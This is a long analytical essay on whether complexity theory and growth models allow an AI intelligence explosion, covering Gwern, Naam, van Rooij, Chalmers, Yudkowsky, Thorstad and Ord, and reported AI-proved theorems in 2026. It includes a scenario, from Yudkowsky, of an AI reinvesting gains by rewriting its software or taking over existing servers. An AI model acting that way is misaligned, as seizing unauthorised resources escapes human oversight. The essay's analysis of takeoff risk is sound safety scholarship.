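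Gwern's other examples are mostly contests as well. A horse can win a race by a fraction of a second. A shipping company that cuts the last 1% or 2% of waste from its routes has a major advantage, because shipping profit margins are only a few percent. Outside contests, a small advantage often has a small effect. A wheat farmer whose harvest is 1% larger has 1% more to sell. The claim that slightly better performance brings only slightly greater rewards is false for war, finance and much of business, but roughly true for plenty of ordinary work.

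Small rewards can accumulate. An investor who earns 7% a year turns $1,000 into about $29,000 over fifty years, while one who earns 8% ends up with about $47,000. This refutes the claim that small rewards never matter in the long run. But the second investor's money takes nine years to double every time, so compound growth can make somebody very rich without resembling an intelligence explosion.

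### From the fly to the human brain

Diminishing returns also failed to stop brains from changing the world. Gwern compares animals by their number of neurons:

| Animal | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Fly | 250,000 |
| Cockroach | 1 million |
| Frog | 16 million |
| House mouse | 71 million |
| Octopus | 500 million |
| Cat | 760 million |
| Capuchin monkey | almost 4 billion |
| Human | 86 billion |
| Elephant | 267 billion |

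Each extra neuron seems to add less intelligence than the one before. A mouse has 284 times as many neurons as a fly, but it is hard to argue that it is 284 times as clever. A cat has about eleven times as many neurons as a mouse, but is still worse at catching mice than you might expect.

If every doubling in neurons added the same amount of intelligence, a person, with 113 times as many neurons as a cat, would be as far above a cat as a cat is above an animal with 6.7 million neurons, less than half as many as a frog has. That gap sounds too small to explain how humans were able to reach the moon.

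Gwern turns this into a parable about two roundworms with 302 neurons each. One suggests that a far more intelligent creature might be possible. The other replies that finding the best way through a maze is exponentially difficult, so a worm with a thousand neurons would hardly do better and would need too much food. A week later, construction workers flatten their compost heap to build houses. The sceptical worm's reasoning closely resembles the eight-step argument, and we know its conclusion is false because humans are far more intelligent than roundworms.

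This is good evidence that greater intelligence can have large consequences even if each gain is harder to achieve than the last. It is much weaker evidence about the speed of self-improvement, because human evolution involved no loop in which cleverer brains designed cleverer ones. Gwern says that humans transformed the planet in the blink of an eye, which is true by the standards of evolution but extremely slow compared with a takeoff in days or weeks. People with brains much like ours also lived as hunters and gatherers for most of their history, and much of what came later depended on larger populations and on knowledge passed from one generation to the next.

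Neuron counts are also only a rough guide to intelligence. An elephant has three times as many neurons as a person, which Gwern attributes partly to the demands of its enormous body.

### Copies

An AI would not need to beat people at any particular task to change the world. Gwern imagines software copies of human brains that are no better than the originals at solving hard problems, but could outnumber people if billions of them ran on cheap devices. Training a world champion at Go takes more than fifteen years and starts with millions of children taking up the game, whereas anyone with the program AlphaZero can copy it to another computer.

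Hertling had made the same point with chess programs. The point refutes the inference that if each AI makes little difference, all AIs together make little difference. One extra bookkeeper has no effect on the economy, but a hundred million would put every human bookkeeper out of work.

Gwern's point that an AI could copy itself refutes Naam's original 70% figure, but not the revised version, in which every successor is at least a little better than its designer. Copying only guarantees a successor as good as the original, and in the revised version the AI can already build a better one.

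Copies could still help in the revised version by sharing the research. A hundred copies, each with its own hardware, could do up to a hundred times as much work, and with a difficulty exponent of 2 that would raise the ceiling from 4 to 400. But they would need a hundred times as many chips. On a fixed number of chips, twice as many copies would each run at half the speed, so copying alone wouldn't increase the total work.

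### Myhrvold's mathematicians

In Scientific American's *What the History of Math Can Teach Us* (2018), Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's first chief technology officer, cited theorems from complexity theory showing that some mathematical problems will always be hard or even impossible for computers. He concluded that anyone who can help computers tackle harder problems "need never fear for lack of work", at least for now.

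His article was mainly about jobs. Computers replaced the people NASA once employed to do calculations by hand. Yet the programmers, mathematicians and physicists who do computing for NASA now far outnumber the human calculators of the 1960s, because every improvement in computers made new kinds of problems worth attempting. He expected AI to create more work for people in the same way.

Gwern replies that Myhrvold's own examples undermine his argument. In the same passage, Myhrvold mentions that programs already play chess and Go at superhuman levels. Go is difficult in the technical sense he relies on, and even working out who is winning may be harder than the problems in NP. But a program only has to beat people, who play badly, and can do that without playing perfectly. Gwern cites an estimate by Choi and colleagues that human professionals lose about 1.2 percentage points of their chance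 of winning with every move.

Myhrvold's argument has another gap, because proving that no computer can solve a certain problem gives no reason to think that a person can.

His reassurance looks even weaker since the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture and a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis. The theorems he was thinking of are still true, but they concern methods that must work on every problem in an infinite family, whereas the Riemann hypothesis was one statement and needed only one proof. These results may well open up more questions than they close, as he would expect, but he would have to explain why people, and not AI, would get the job of answering them.

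In March 2025 he gave a different reason for doubt, based on missing ideas rather than complexity theory. Cosmic Log's *Prediction* (2025) quotes him as saying that AI still couldn't create a new abstract concept, "imbue it with meaning and then reason about it". He thought AI would get there, but only after at least one more "miracle", and said he had at various times estimated three to five.

### Better than people, or better and better?

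The LessWrong commenter tofly thinks Gwern missed the point. Gwern gives many reasons to expect AI that outperforms people at particular tasks, but the argument from complexity, as tofly understands it, is about whether an AI could rapidly and repeatedly improve itself until its intelligence looked godlike. An AI could be superhuman at every task without ever improving itself in that way.

tofly's own example has aged badly. The comment says that protein folding would be difficult for any AI, however intelligent, because the problem is NP-hard. But the main objection is right about most of Gwern's essay. A short route through 85,900 cities doesn't make the next route any easier to find. A chess program that wins 99.8% of its matches is no better at designing chess programs. These examples show that an AI can be much better than people and that the difference can matter, but they leave open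 whether each improvement would bring the next one sooner.

Gwern would reply that an intelligence explosion doesn't need endless improvement to matter. Neither Good nor Vinge said it did. A runaway train has a limited speed but can still cause a disaster. Gwern argues that wherever the improvement ends, it will end above human level, and that this is what makes it important. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, even gains that soon taper off are a reason to worry, because AI could improve faster than safety research and society's ability to respond.

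This is a good answer to anyone who finds a ceiling reassuring. But Gwern is a little unfair to call Naam's standard a straw man. Vinge did predict that each mind would build a smarter one in less time than the last. Naam was attacking that prediction, and showing that a slower process would also be dangerous doesn't defend it.

tofly offers a separate reason to doubt a runaway. There is probably a best design for an AI, at least for any given environment, and it is probably fairly simple. Once somebody has found it, further gains can come only from better hardware and other resources. Someone who replied to the comment pointed out that this is compatible with a very sudden change. Suppose the best design is vastly more intelligent than any person, and people first build a clumsy AI of about human level. If that AI then finds the best design, the world goes from human-level to vastly superhuman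 AI in one step. Self-improvement would have happened only once, so it wouldn't be an intelligence explosion as defined here, but few people would find the distinction comforting. Nobody knows whether such a design exists or how far above human intelligence it would be.

Gwern shows that complexity theory doesn't rule out AI far more capable than people, or large consequences if it arrives, but the essay doesn't show that a sudden explosion would follow. Naam shows that self-improvement slows down if minds get harder to design faster than the designers improve and nobody supplies extra hardware or other help. He hasn't shown that this is true of real AI research. Testing that requires measuring how much more work each improvement takes.

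Gwern concludes that complexity classes "offer little guidance" about what people or AI can do, and at most show that neither is omnipotent. This slightly overstates the case, because complexity is often a useful clue. Sorting a list is easy and simulating a large molecule exactly is hard, as their complexity suggests. But nobody has established the complexity of designing a mind, or even agreed on how to measure the size of the problem. Neither Gwern nor Naam attempts the analysis that Gwern says is needed to put a real limit on AI. Someone would have to work out how computing power turns into better performance on many different tasks, how much more computing power the AI could get, and what economic, military or social effects would follow.

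## What hardness theorems prove about AI

Naam argued by analogy with hard problems. Other critics have gone further and claimed that hardness theorems rule out human-level AI, at least for the foreseeable future.

The most famous question about hardness is P versus NP. P contains the problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP contains those whose solutions it can check quickly. The question is whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Nobody knows, but most computer scientists think the answer is no.

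Scott Aaronson, the complexity theorist whom Gwern quotes, has pointed out that the answer to whether P equals NP applies to people as much as to machines. Nobody can look at a map of 85,900 cities and see the shortest route. So even if P and NP differ, that can't show that AI will fall short of people.

An argument against human-level AI therefore needs a problem that is hard for machines but not for people. One candidate is obtaining a working mind. Evolution has already given people working brains, but an AI developer has to find a program that works just as well, which could be hard even if running the program is easy.

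### Dr Ingenia's problem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to prove that no engineer could find a program for human-level thinking by learning from data in a feasible amount of time. They accept that thinking is a form of computation, and their proof still works if a computer could run such a program quickly.

"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" describes a hypothetical engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data on human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. Dr Ingenia can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The task is to find a program that fits in the available memory and picks human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance. If 5 of the 100 possible responses to a situation are ones a person might give, a random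 choice is right 5% of the time, so a program that was right 6% of the time would be enough.

To show that even this is too hard, van Rooij and colleagues use a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A computer receives examples, each with a string of bits and one further bit to predict. It is told that either some short, fast program predicts the extra bit perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and it has to work out which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard.

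The argument then goes like this:

1. Suppose Dr Ingenia has a fast learning method that works.
2. Give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, with each string as a "situation" and the extra bit as the "behaviour".
3. Run it several times, test the resulting programs on fresh examples, and keep the best one.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, none exists.

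Dr Ingenia's method would therefore solve an NP-hard problem quickly. Assuming that nobody can do that, no such method exists.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the near future will be a "decoy" at best, and will be wrong in "exponentially many situations". They also reject the idea of building a mind one ability at a time, because putting the pieces together would mean solving the same intractable problem.

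### Guerzhoy's reply

The mistake is in the second step. Guerzhoy points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow any pattern that a computer can generate quickly, while Dr Ingenia's examples come from people. A method could therefore be excellent at learning human behaviour and still fail on Perfect-vs-Chance. The proof needs a method that can learn every pattern that a computer can generate quickly, and computer scientists have long believed that no fast method can.

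Guerzhoy shows the problem by applying the proof to a different task. The proof uses no facts about people, so you could replace "human behaviour" with "the right labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known image collection. The same steps would then prove that no machine can feasibly learn to label these photographs, although neural networks learned to do it well in 2012. The argument would also prove that a machine can't learn to tell dark pictures from light ones.

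Human behaviour has a lot of structure. People playing chess mostly make legal moves, and people writing English mostly put words in a sensible order. A learning method that suits this structure can succeed where a blind search would take far too long. AlphaFold succeeded for a similar reason. According to *A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic*, the proteins found in nature belong to only a few thousand families of shapes.

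Finding a part of human behaviour that really is unlearnable would not be enough to repair the proof. Guerzhoy considers a person who encrypts messages with pen, paper and a secret key. No machine could learn to predict the output without seeing the key, but neither could another person, so failing at this does not put a machine below human level.

Guerzhoy is right, and his objection is enough to defeat the proof. He thinks nobody has proved whether learning human behaviour is easy or hard. The practical evidence suggests that AI can at least learn much of it. When a language model predicts the next word of a document, it is choosing human-like behaviour, and it does so far more often than chance, even when the document is as long as a book. Van Rooij and colleagues would answer that AI looks human-like only until someone tests it rigorously. Models do still fail some questions that most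 people find easy, but to meet the theorem's standard they need only do slightly better than chance.

The theorem describes how the work grows as situations become more complex without limit, so no test result could contradict it. But people don't face situations of unlimited complexity, and an AI that does their jobs wouldn't have to either.

Even a repaired proof would apply only to imitation. Human-level AI has to do intellectual work as well as people do, and it can reach that level in other ways, such as practising on problems with checkable answers. Imitation could not have given an AI a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, because there was no human proof to copy.

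### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Hirahara's result, like most hardness results, is useful only if an unproved assumption holds. In October 2026, one of the most widely used of these assumptions turned out to be false.

It concerned a problem called 3-SAT. A host choosing dinner guests might have a long list of rules such as "invite Joe, or invite Priya, or don't invite Sam". Each rule can be satisfied in up to three ways. The problem is to determine whether any guest list satisfies all the rules.

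With n possible guests there are 2^n lists to try, or about 10^30 for 100 guests. The fastest known method in August 2026, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, took about 1.307^n steps, or roughly 400 billion for 100 guests. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, researchers might lower the 1.307, but never below some fixed number greater than 1. A stronger version covers rules with more options and implies that, as the number of options grows, no method can do much better than trying every list.

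OpenAI's AI found a method that eventually beats every such number, which refutes both versions. Anthropic soon released a refutation of its own. The theorist Lance Fortnow explains the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog he writes with Bill Gasarch. The old methods take 2 to the power of some fixed multiple of n. In the new one, the power is proportional to

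n × log log n / √(log n)

The fraction that multiplies n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the method is "subexponential". But it shrinks extraordinarily slowly, and the word "proportional" hides a constant. Here is what happens if that constant is 1 and the logarithms are in base 2:

| Possible guests | Trying every list | Earlier record | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2^100 | 2^39 | 2^106 |
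| 1 million | 2^1,000,000 | 2^386,000 | 2^967,000 |

With 100 guests, the new method is slower than trying every list. It overtakes the earlier record only at about 10^168 guests, while the observable universe has about 10^80 atoms. The method's practical value depends on the constant, which the theory ignores. If the constant were a tenth as large, the method could be faster even for 100 guests. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the method will ever beat the programs people already use.

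The refutation did more damage to other theorems. Researchers had used the hypothesis to show that many problems are hard, such as finding a group of k people who all know each other in a crowd of n. Checking every group takes roughly n^k steps, and the hypothesis implied that no method could do much better. The stronger version implied that counting the changes needed to turn one text into another takes time that grows nearly as the square of their length. Fortnow stresses that these conclusions may still be true, but the hypothesis no longer supports them.

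The new method doesn't help with every NP-hard problem, either. You can translate a travelling salesman problem into 3-SAT, but the translation adds too many variables. If 50 cities became 2,500 variables, for example, even a much better 3-SAT method could take longer than solving the original problem directly.

Another of OpenAI's October results, in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), improves the best method for Subset Sum, the problem of picking numbers from a list that add up to a given total. The number of steps for a list of n numbers falls from about 2^(0.5n) to 2^(0.49n), which is twice as fast when n is 100.

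### The limit on matrix multiplication

A month later, OpenAI's AI proved a permanent limit on matrix multiplication, the operation on which neural networks spend most of their computing time.

A matrix is a grid of numbers. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices produces another grid with n² entries, and the ordinary method uses n multiplications for each entry, or n³ in all. If n doubles, the work grows eightfold. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. By cutting a large matrix into quarters, and the quarters into quarters, he could save one multiplication in eight at every level. When n doubles, the work then grows sevenfold, so the total is proportional to about n^2.81.

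As Maier recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), decades of work lowered the exponent of matrix multiplication to about 2.371 by 2024. Many researchers expected it to reach 2. It cannot be lower than 2, because writing down the product of two n × n matrices takes n² steps. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI lowered the exponent to 9/4, or 2.25, and on 24 November the AI proved that no method can go lower.

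The proof works by contradiction. Someone with a method that beat 9/4 could use it repeatedly to shrink a network that checks whether all the words in a list are different. Repeated shrinking would take the network below the minimum size that a separate theorem sets for such networks.

Here is what the exponents mean for matrices with n = 10,000, about the size that large language models use. The figures ignore constants:

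| Method | Exponent | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 | 1 trillion |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | about 170 billion |
| Best known in 2024 | 2.371 | about 3 billion |
| Best possible | 2.25 | 1 billion |

If constant factors are ignored, the ordinary method takes 1,000 times as many operations as the best possible one. AI may not get a thousandfold speed-up, however, because the new method takes some constant times n^2.25 operations. If the constant is 1,000, the two methods tie at n = 10,000. If it is a million, the new method is faster only when n is above 100 million, and a single matrix of that size would fill 20 million gigabytes at two bytes per entry. Computer scientists call methods like this "galactic" because they are faster only at sizes nobody will ever need. Maier expects no change in practical computing.

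The lower limit is a stronger constraint because it includes a constant. Any method needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions aren't counted. For n = 10,000 that is about 500 million, compared with a trillion for the ordinary method. However intelligent an AI becomes, it can't cut the number of multiplications at this size by more than a factor of 2,000.

That still doesn't limit how capable AI can become. Developers can design networks that need fewer or smaller matrix multiplications, accept approximate answers, or build faster chips. The theorem also covers methods that add, subtract, multiply and divide whole numbers, but not every method that works directly on bits, as Gasarch explains in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026). He says the same limit probably holds for those methods too.

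### Assumed limits and proven limits

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that problems such as 3-SAT need exponential time, was well regarded. Beame's 2024 lecture notes, *ETH, SETH and Fine-Grained Complexity, Lifting*, said it "seems a reasonable stronger conjecture" than P differing from NP. The main evidence was that over fifty years of searching had produced methods barely better than trying every possible solution. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on the Computational Complexity blog, Gasarch published two-year-old notes on similar conjectures. His reasons for believing them were that many people had tried and failed to disprove them, which he admitted wasn't mathematical evidence, and that it was his opinion.

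A record of failure partly reflects the abilities of whoever was searching. AI has now found a method that people missed, so people's difficulty with a problem has become weaker evidence that an AI would find it hard. This also applies to designing minds, and it counts against Naam's intuition that the difficulty must be steep.

But AI has also confirmed some suspected limits. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow named several assumptions that he thought nobody would disprove soon. One was the stronger version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which lasted another ten years. Another was the Unique Games Conjecture. Fortnow reports in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that OpenAI's AI proved it in October.

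The conjecture limits how well a fast method can approximate an answer. Suppose a museum wants a guard at at least one end of every corridor, and wants to hire as few guards as possible. A simple method never uses more than twice the minimum number of guards. Now that the conjecture has been proved, we know no fast method can guarantee using at most 1.99 times the minimum, unless P equals NP. Approximation was one of Gwern's ways around hard problems, and it evidently has limits too, although a particular museum may be much easier than the worst case.

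Limits that don't rest on any assumption are rarer and mostly much weaker. Faisal reports in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (2026) that the AI proved one on the way to the matrix theorem. It showed that when a circuit working on bits checks a list for repeats, the work must grow slightly faster than the list. All earlier limits of this kind were only proportional to the length of the input. Nobody is close to proving that an NP-hard problem takes exponential work. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic both proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the claim that P and NP differ, but P versus NP itself remains open.

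Whether P equals NP may matter less for AI than people once thought. If they were equal and we had a practical algorithm for NP problems, a computer could find any proof of reasonable length. Fortnow observes that AI already finds proofs without such an algorithm, and asks what anyone would still need one for, apart from breaking codes.

No theorem so far gives a value for k, Naam's difficulty exponent. The exponent 9/4 relates work to the width of a matrix, while k relates work to the intelligence of the mind being built. To get from one to the other, you would have to know how much wider the matrices must be in a mind that is twice as intelligent. Suppose, for simplicity, that building a mind consisted entirely of a fixed number of matrix multiplications by the best possible method. The theorem would still be consistent with very different values of k. If doubling the intelligence took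 matrices 10% wider, k would be about 0.3, and self-improvement would accelerate. If it took matrices twice as wide, k would be 2.25, and if it took matrices ten times as wide, k would be about 7.5.

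## Growth models of self-improvement

No theorem establishes how quickly the work needed to design each better mind grows, so philosophers and economists have worked out what would follow from different possible rates. Their models reduce the question of whether an intelligence explosion will happen to a few numbers that researchers can try to measure, though the models can't show that one will happen.

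### Chalmers and proportional gains

Good never explained why each machine should improve on the last by as much as the last improved on its designer. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) identified the assumption Good needed and called it the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Under this thesis, if people can build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build another that is 10% more intelligent again.

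At that rate, the 49th machine would be more than a hundred times as intelligent as a person. Chalmers points out that the thesis doesn't have to hold forever, only for enough generations to reach a level we would call superintelligent.

An intelligence explosion could fail much sooner. In one of Chalmers's examples, a 10% gain leads to a gain of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, for a total of only about 21%. Chalmers calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he doubts that they would set in so early, because small differences in ability can have large effects. He gives the example of Turing, who designed a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important. He thinks an explosion is more likely to fail for other reasons, such as a disaster or a decision not to build the machines.

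Even if the thesis is true, it doesn't make progress accelerate. *Why AI may not foom*, an essay from the forum LessWrong, expresses it as an equation for exponential growth. If every generation took five years, the 49th machine would arrive after 245 years. Chalmers gets a faster process by adding that the machines would run on hardware much faster than brains.

The thesis also depends on how we measure intelligence. Chalmers accepts that if it is true on one scale, it is almost certainly false on another, such as a logarithmic one. He suggests replacing intelligence with any ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming. An AI that programs better than people could write an AI that programs better still, whatever "intelligence" means. Other abilities would then improve only if they correlate with programming ability, and he finds this more plausible for doing science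 than for being happy.

### Yudkowsky and reinvested thinking

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats self-improvement as an investment. An AI uses some of its thinking to develop better algorithms or hardware, which let it think more or better. The outcome depends on whether each round of thinking produces enough improvement to make the next round larger.

He compares this to the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led, on average, to 1.0006 new ones, so the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. If the average had been slightly below 1, the reaction would have died out.

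The speed of growth also depended on the length of each round. Most of the new neutrons appeared at once, but about 0.6% came after a delay, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same return of 1.0006 per round, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast as it actually did.

Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes for AI:

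- In a "fizzle", exponentially more thinking buys only steady gains, and self-improvement soon peters out.
- In a "combustion", AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy. Yudkowsky cites a forecast by the economist Robin Hanson that the economy would double every month to every year.
- In an "explosion", an AI reinvests its gains quickly by rewriting its software or taking over existing servers, without waiting for new chip factories.

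He argues for the explosion partly because our own intelligence didn't take exponentially longer to evolve at each step. Getting from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He also points out that the chess program Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points higher than Deep Blue while using a fifth of the computing power, so better algorithms can sometimes replace a lot of hardware.

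One of Yudkowsky's arguments starts from a version of Solomonoff's model. If the engineers who double the speed of computers every 18 months ran on those computers, the next doubling would take 9 months, the one after that 4.5 months, and the speed would become infinite after 36 months. Yudkowsky doesn't believe the date, but he thinks the argument hints at something important. He argues that if chips were so hard to improve that faster engineers could not speed up progress, human engineers could not have kept Moore's Law going for so long.

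This overlooks that they could have done it by hiring more engineers. Yudkowsky knows that Intel's research spending grew exponentially, but he notes that its chips improved even faster. Whether this saves the argument depends on how much faster they improved.

### Thorstad's objections

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) argues that nobody has given good evidence for the growth an intelligence explosion would need. The paper disputes the strong claim that self-improvement would keep accelerating until AI was orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

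Accelerating growth often stops. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues calculated that the world's population would be infinite by 2026 if its growth kept accelerating. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at about 11 billion.

Thorstad criticises Chalmers for supporting the proportionality thesis with little more than the example of Turing. The example is "local rather than global", meaning that it describes one moment rather than a long series of improvements. It also comes from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. Many people of Turing's time may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, so intelligence differs from the ability to design machines.

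Thorstad's criticisms of Chalmers are fair, and he also gives positive reasons to expect a slowdown. The main one is that good ideas get harder to find. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. He sees no reason why AI researchers would avoid this problem, because the easiest discoveries run out whether humans or AIs are looking for them.

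Ideas will probably get harder to find, but AI that does research also increases the number or speed of researchers. These effects oppose each other, and only a calculation can show which is larger.

### The standard growth equation

Recent models of self-improvement mostly start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technology in general. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, explains it in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*:

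yearly gain in A = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

For AI, A is efficiency (how much research an AI does per chip), L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant.

The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating work or getting in each other's way. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 62%. The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 1, a fixed team adds the same amount to A every year, so its percentage gains shrink as A grows.

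Whenever β is above 0, a fixed number of human researchers can't sustain even exponential growth. This changes if AI does all the research, because more efficient AI supplies more labour. With a fixed number of chips, C, the labour L equals C × A. Substituting this into the equation and dividing by A gives the proportional growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

As A rises, the growth rate rises if λ is greater than β, and falls if λ is smaller. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research, so progress accelerates when r is above 1. (Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, which passes 1 at the same point.)

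The parameter r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. If r is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency needs four times as much research as the one before, so researchers who are twice as fast take twice as long to achieve it. At the threshold, where r is 1, each doubling needs twice as much research and takes the same time as the last. If r is 2, each doubling needs 1.41 times as much research and takes 71% as long as the last.

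Ten doublings would make AI about a thousand times as efficient. Here is how long they would take if the first took a year and no work was duplicated.

| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 years | 512 years | 1,023 years |
| 0.8 | 1.2 years | 4.8 years | 25 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 4.2 months | 6.3 years |
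| 2 | 8.5 months | 16 days | 3.3 years |

Computer chips show that progress can accelerate even if ideas are getting harder to find. Thorstad cites a finding that the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling every two years, so research effort must have risen about eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times over the same period, which is about five times per doubling of research effort, so r is about 5.

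With that value, Yudkowsky's series of 18, 9 and 4.5 months becomes 18, 10.3 and 5.9 months, and computer speed becomes infinite after 42 months instead of 36. Chips did get harder to improve, as Thorstad says, but not nearly fast enough to cancel the benefit of faster engineers. However, the calculation leaves out the years it takes to build a chip factory and the physical limits that he expects to end Moore's Law.

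The equation describes AI becoming cheaper to run, not more intelligent. Ord calls this an "efficiency explosion" and regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

### Naam's argument as a growth model

Naam's argument is easy to write as a growth equation, although he did not do so himself. In his version, building a mind of intelligence I takes work proportional to I^k, and each mind starts from scratch, so the series for k = 2 never passes 4. An alternative assumption is that each mind can build on all the earlier research.

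With k at 2, a mind of intelligence 2 represents 4 units of research. In the next round it does 8 more, which makes 12, and the square root of 12 is 3.46. That mind adds 13.9 units, for a total of 25.9, which is enough for a mind of intelligence 5.08. The same method gives the other columns:

| Round | k = 2 | k = 1 | k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.46 | 6 | 18 |
| 3 | 5.08 | 18 | 882 |
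| 4 | 6.80 | 54 | 1.6 million |
| 5 | 8.57 | 162 | 5.3 trillion |

When k is 2, intelligence rises by a little under 2 every round, so it grows without limit but only roughly linearly. When k is 1, it triples every round, which is exponential growth. When k is 0.5, it grows faster than any exponential.

The exponent k and the returns r are two ways of describing the same thing. If creating a mind of intelligence I takes I^k units of research in total, then W units are enough to create one of intelligence W^(1/k). Doubling W therefore doubles intelligence 1/k times, so r = 1/k.

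Naam wrote in 2014 that there is no takeoff unless the difficulty of creating intelligence grows "linearly or very close to linearly". Linear difficulty means that k is 1 and therefore r is 1, the threshold in the standard model, so Naam had the right condition. His mistake was to treat his guess that k is 2 or more (in modern terms, that r is at most 0.5) as if it were nearly established.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

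In the standard equation, efficiency becomes infinite at a definite date if r is above 1. Ord shows that this result depends on two simplifications. The equation uses a fixed power of A and assumes that every discovery speeds up research immediately.

If the growth rate isn't proportional to a fixed power of the quantity, the quantity can grow faster than exponentially without becoming infinite in finite time. Suppose the first doubling takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. The first 31 doublings take just over four years and multiply the original quantity by two billion. After ten years it has doubled more than 12,000 times. The quantity eventually overtakes every exponential, but it is finite on every date because the total time needed for the doublings, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., grows without limit.

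Ord gives an example of how this could happen, in which there are A AI researchers and each one's contribution is proportional to the logarithm of A because they learn a little from one another. But this kind of growth requires a rather special equation, and it could easily be prevented if ideas became even slightly harder to find.

Dropping the assumption of immediate benefit matters more. An AI can't benefit from a better training method until someone trains a new model with it, so improvement comes in rounds. If each round in the table for k = 0.5 takes a year, intelligence reaches 5.3 trillion after five years and keeps growing extremely fast. But it never becomes infinite as long as the rounds have a fixed length.

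For a quantity to become infinite at a definite date, the time per round must shrink so fast that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. The gains must also add up without limit, though each can be tiny. If the nth round takes 1/n of a year, infinitely many rounds take forever, so there is no singularity, however much each round adds. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, which is only slightly less, infinitely many rounds fit into about 101 years, and the total reaches infinity even if the nth round adds only 1/n.

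Growth models in which intelligence becomes infinite by a fixed date leave too little time for the final improvements. Thorstad describes one by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. All growth after the first thousandfold gain has to happen in about three days, which is hardly enough time to train one large model, let alone infinitely many.

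### Solomonoff's example with a minimum round

In Solomonoff's model, each doubling of computer speed takes half as long as the last. Speed reaches infinity in finite time only because the model sets no minimum time for a doubling.

Suppose instead that no round can take less than three months, perhaps because training and testing a new AI takes that long. Each round still doubles the AI's speed, and the first takes 12 months:

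| Speed reached | Month, with no minimum | Month, with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 | 12 |
| 4 times | 18 | 18 |
| 8 times | 21 | 21 |
| 16 times | 22.5 | 24 |
| 32 times | 23.25 | 27 |
| Infinite | 24 | never |

The two columns are identical for the first 21 months. With a minimum length, the rounds take 12, 6 and 3 months, then stay at 3 months, so growth settles into an ordinary exponential. Progress stops accelerating after the third round but continues at the faster pace. The AI then becomes 16 times as fast every year, and after five years it is about 65,000 times as fast as at the start.

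Ord finds it plausible that progress in a real intelligence explosion would begin at the pace of human research and accelerate as AI shortened each round of improvement. It would then grow exponentially at a much higher rate, before levelling off as the AI approached some limit. The kind of chip, the kind of algorithm or a shortage of training data could set that limit below the highest intelligence possible, so two explosions might end at very different levels.

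The minimum round length therefore rules out a singularity, but it does not by itself ensure that progress would be slow. If the minimum were five years, governments would have time to respond to each new generation, but if it were a week, the result would be hard to distinguish from the near-instant change Vinge described.

### What measurements can tell us

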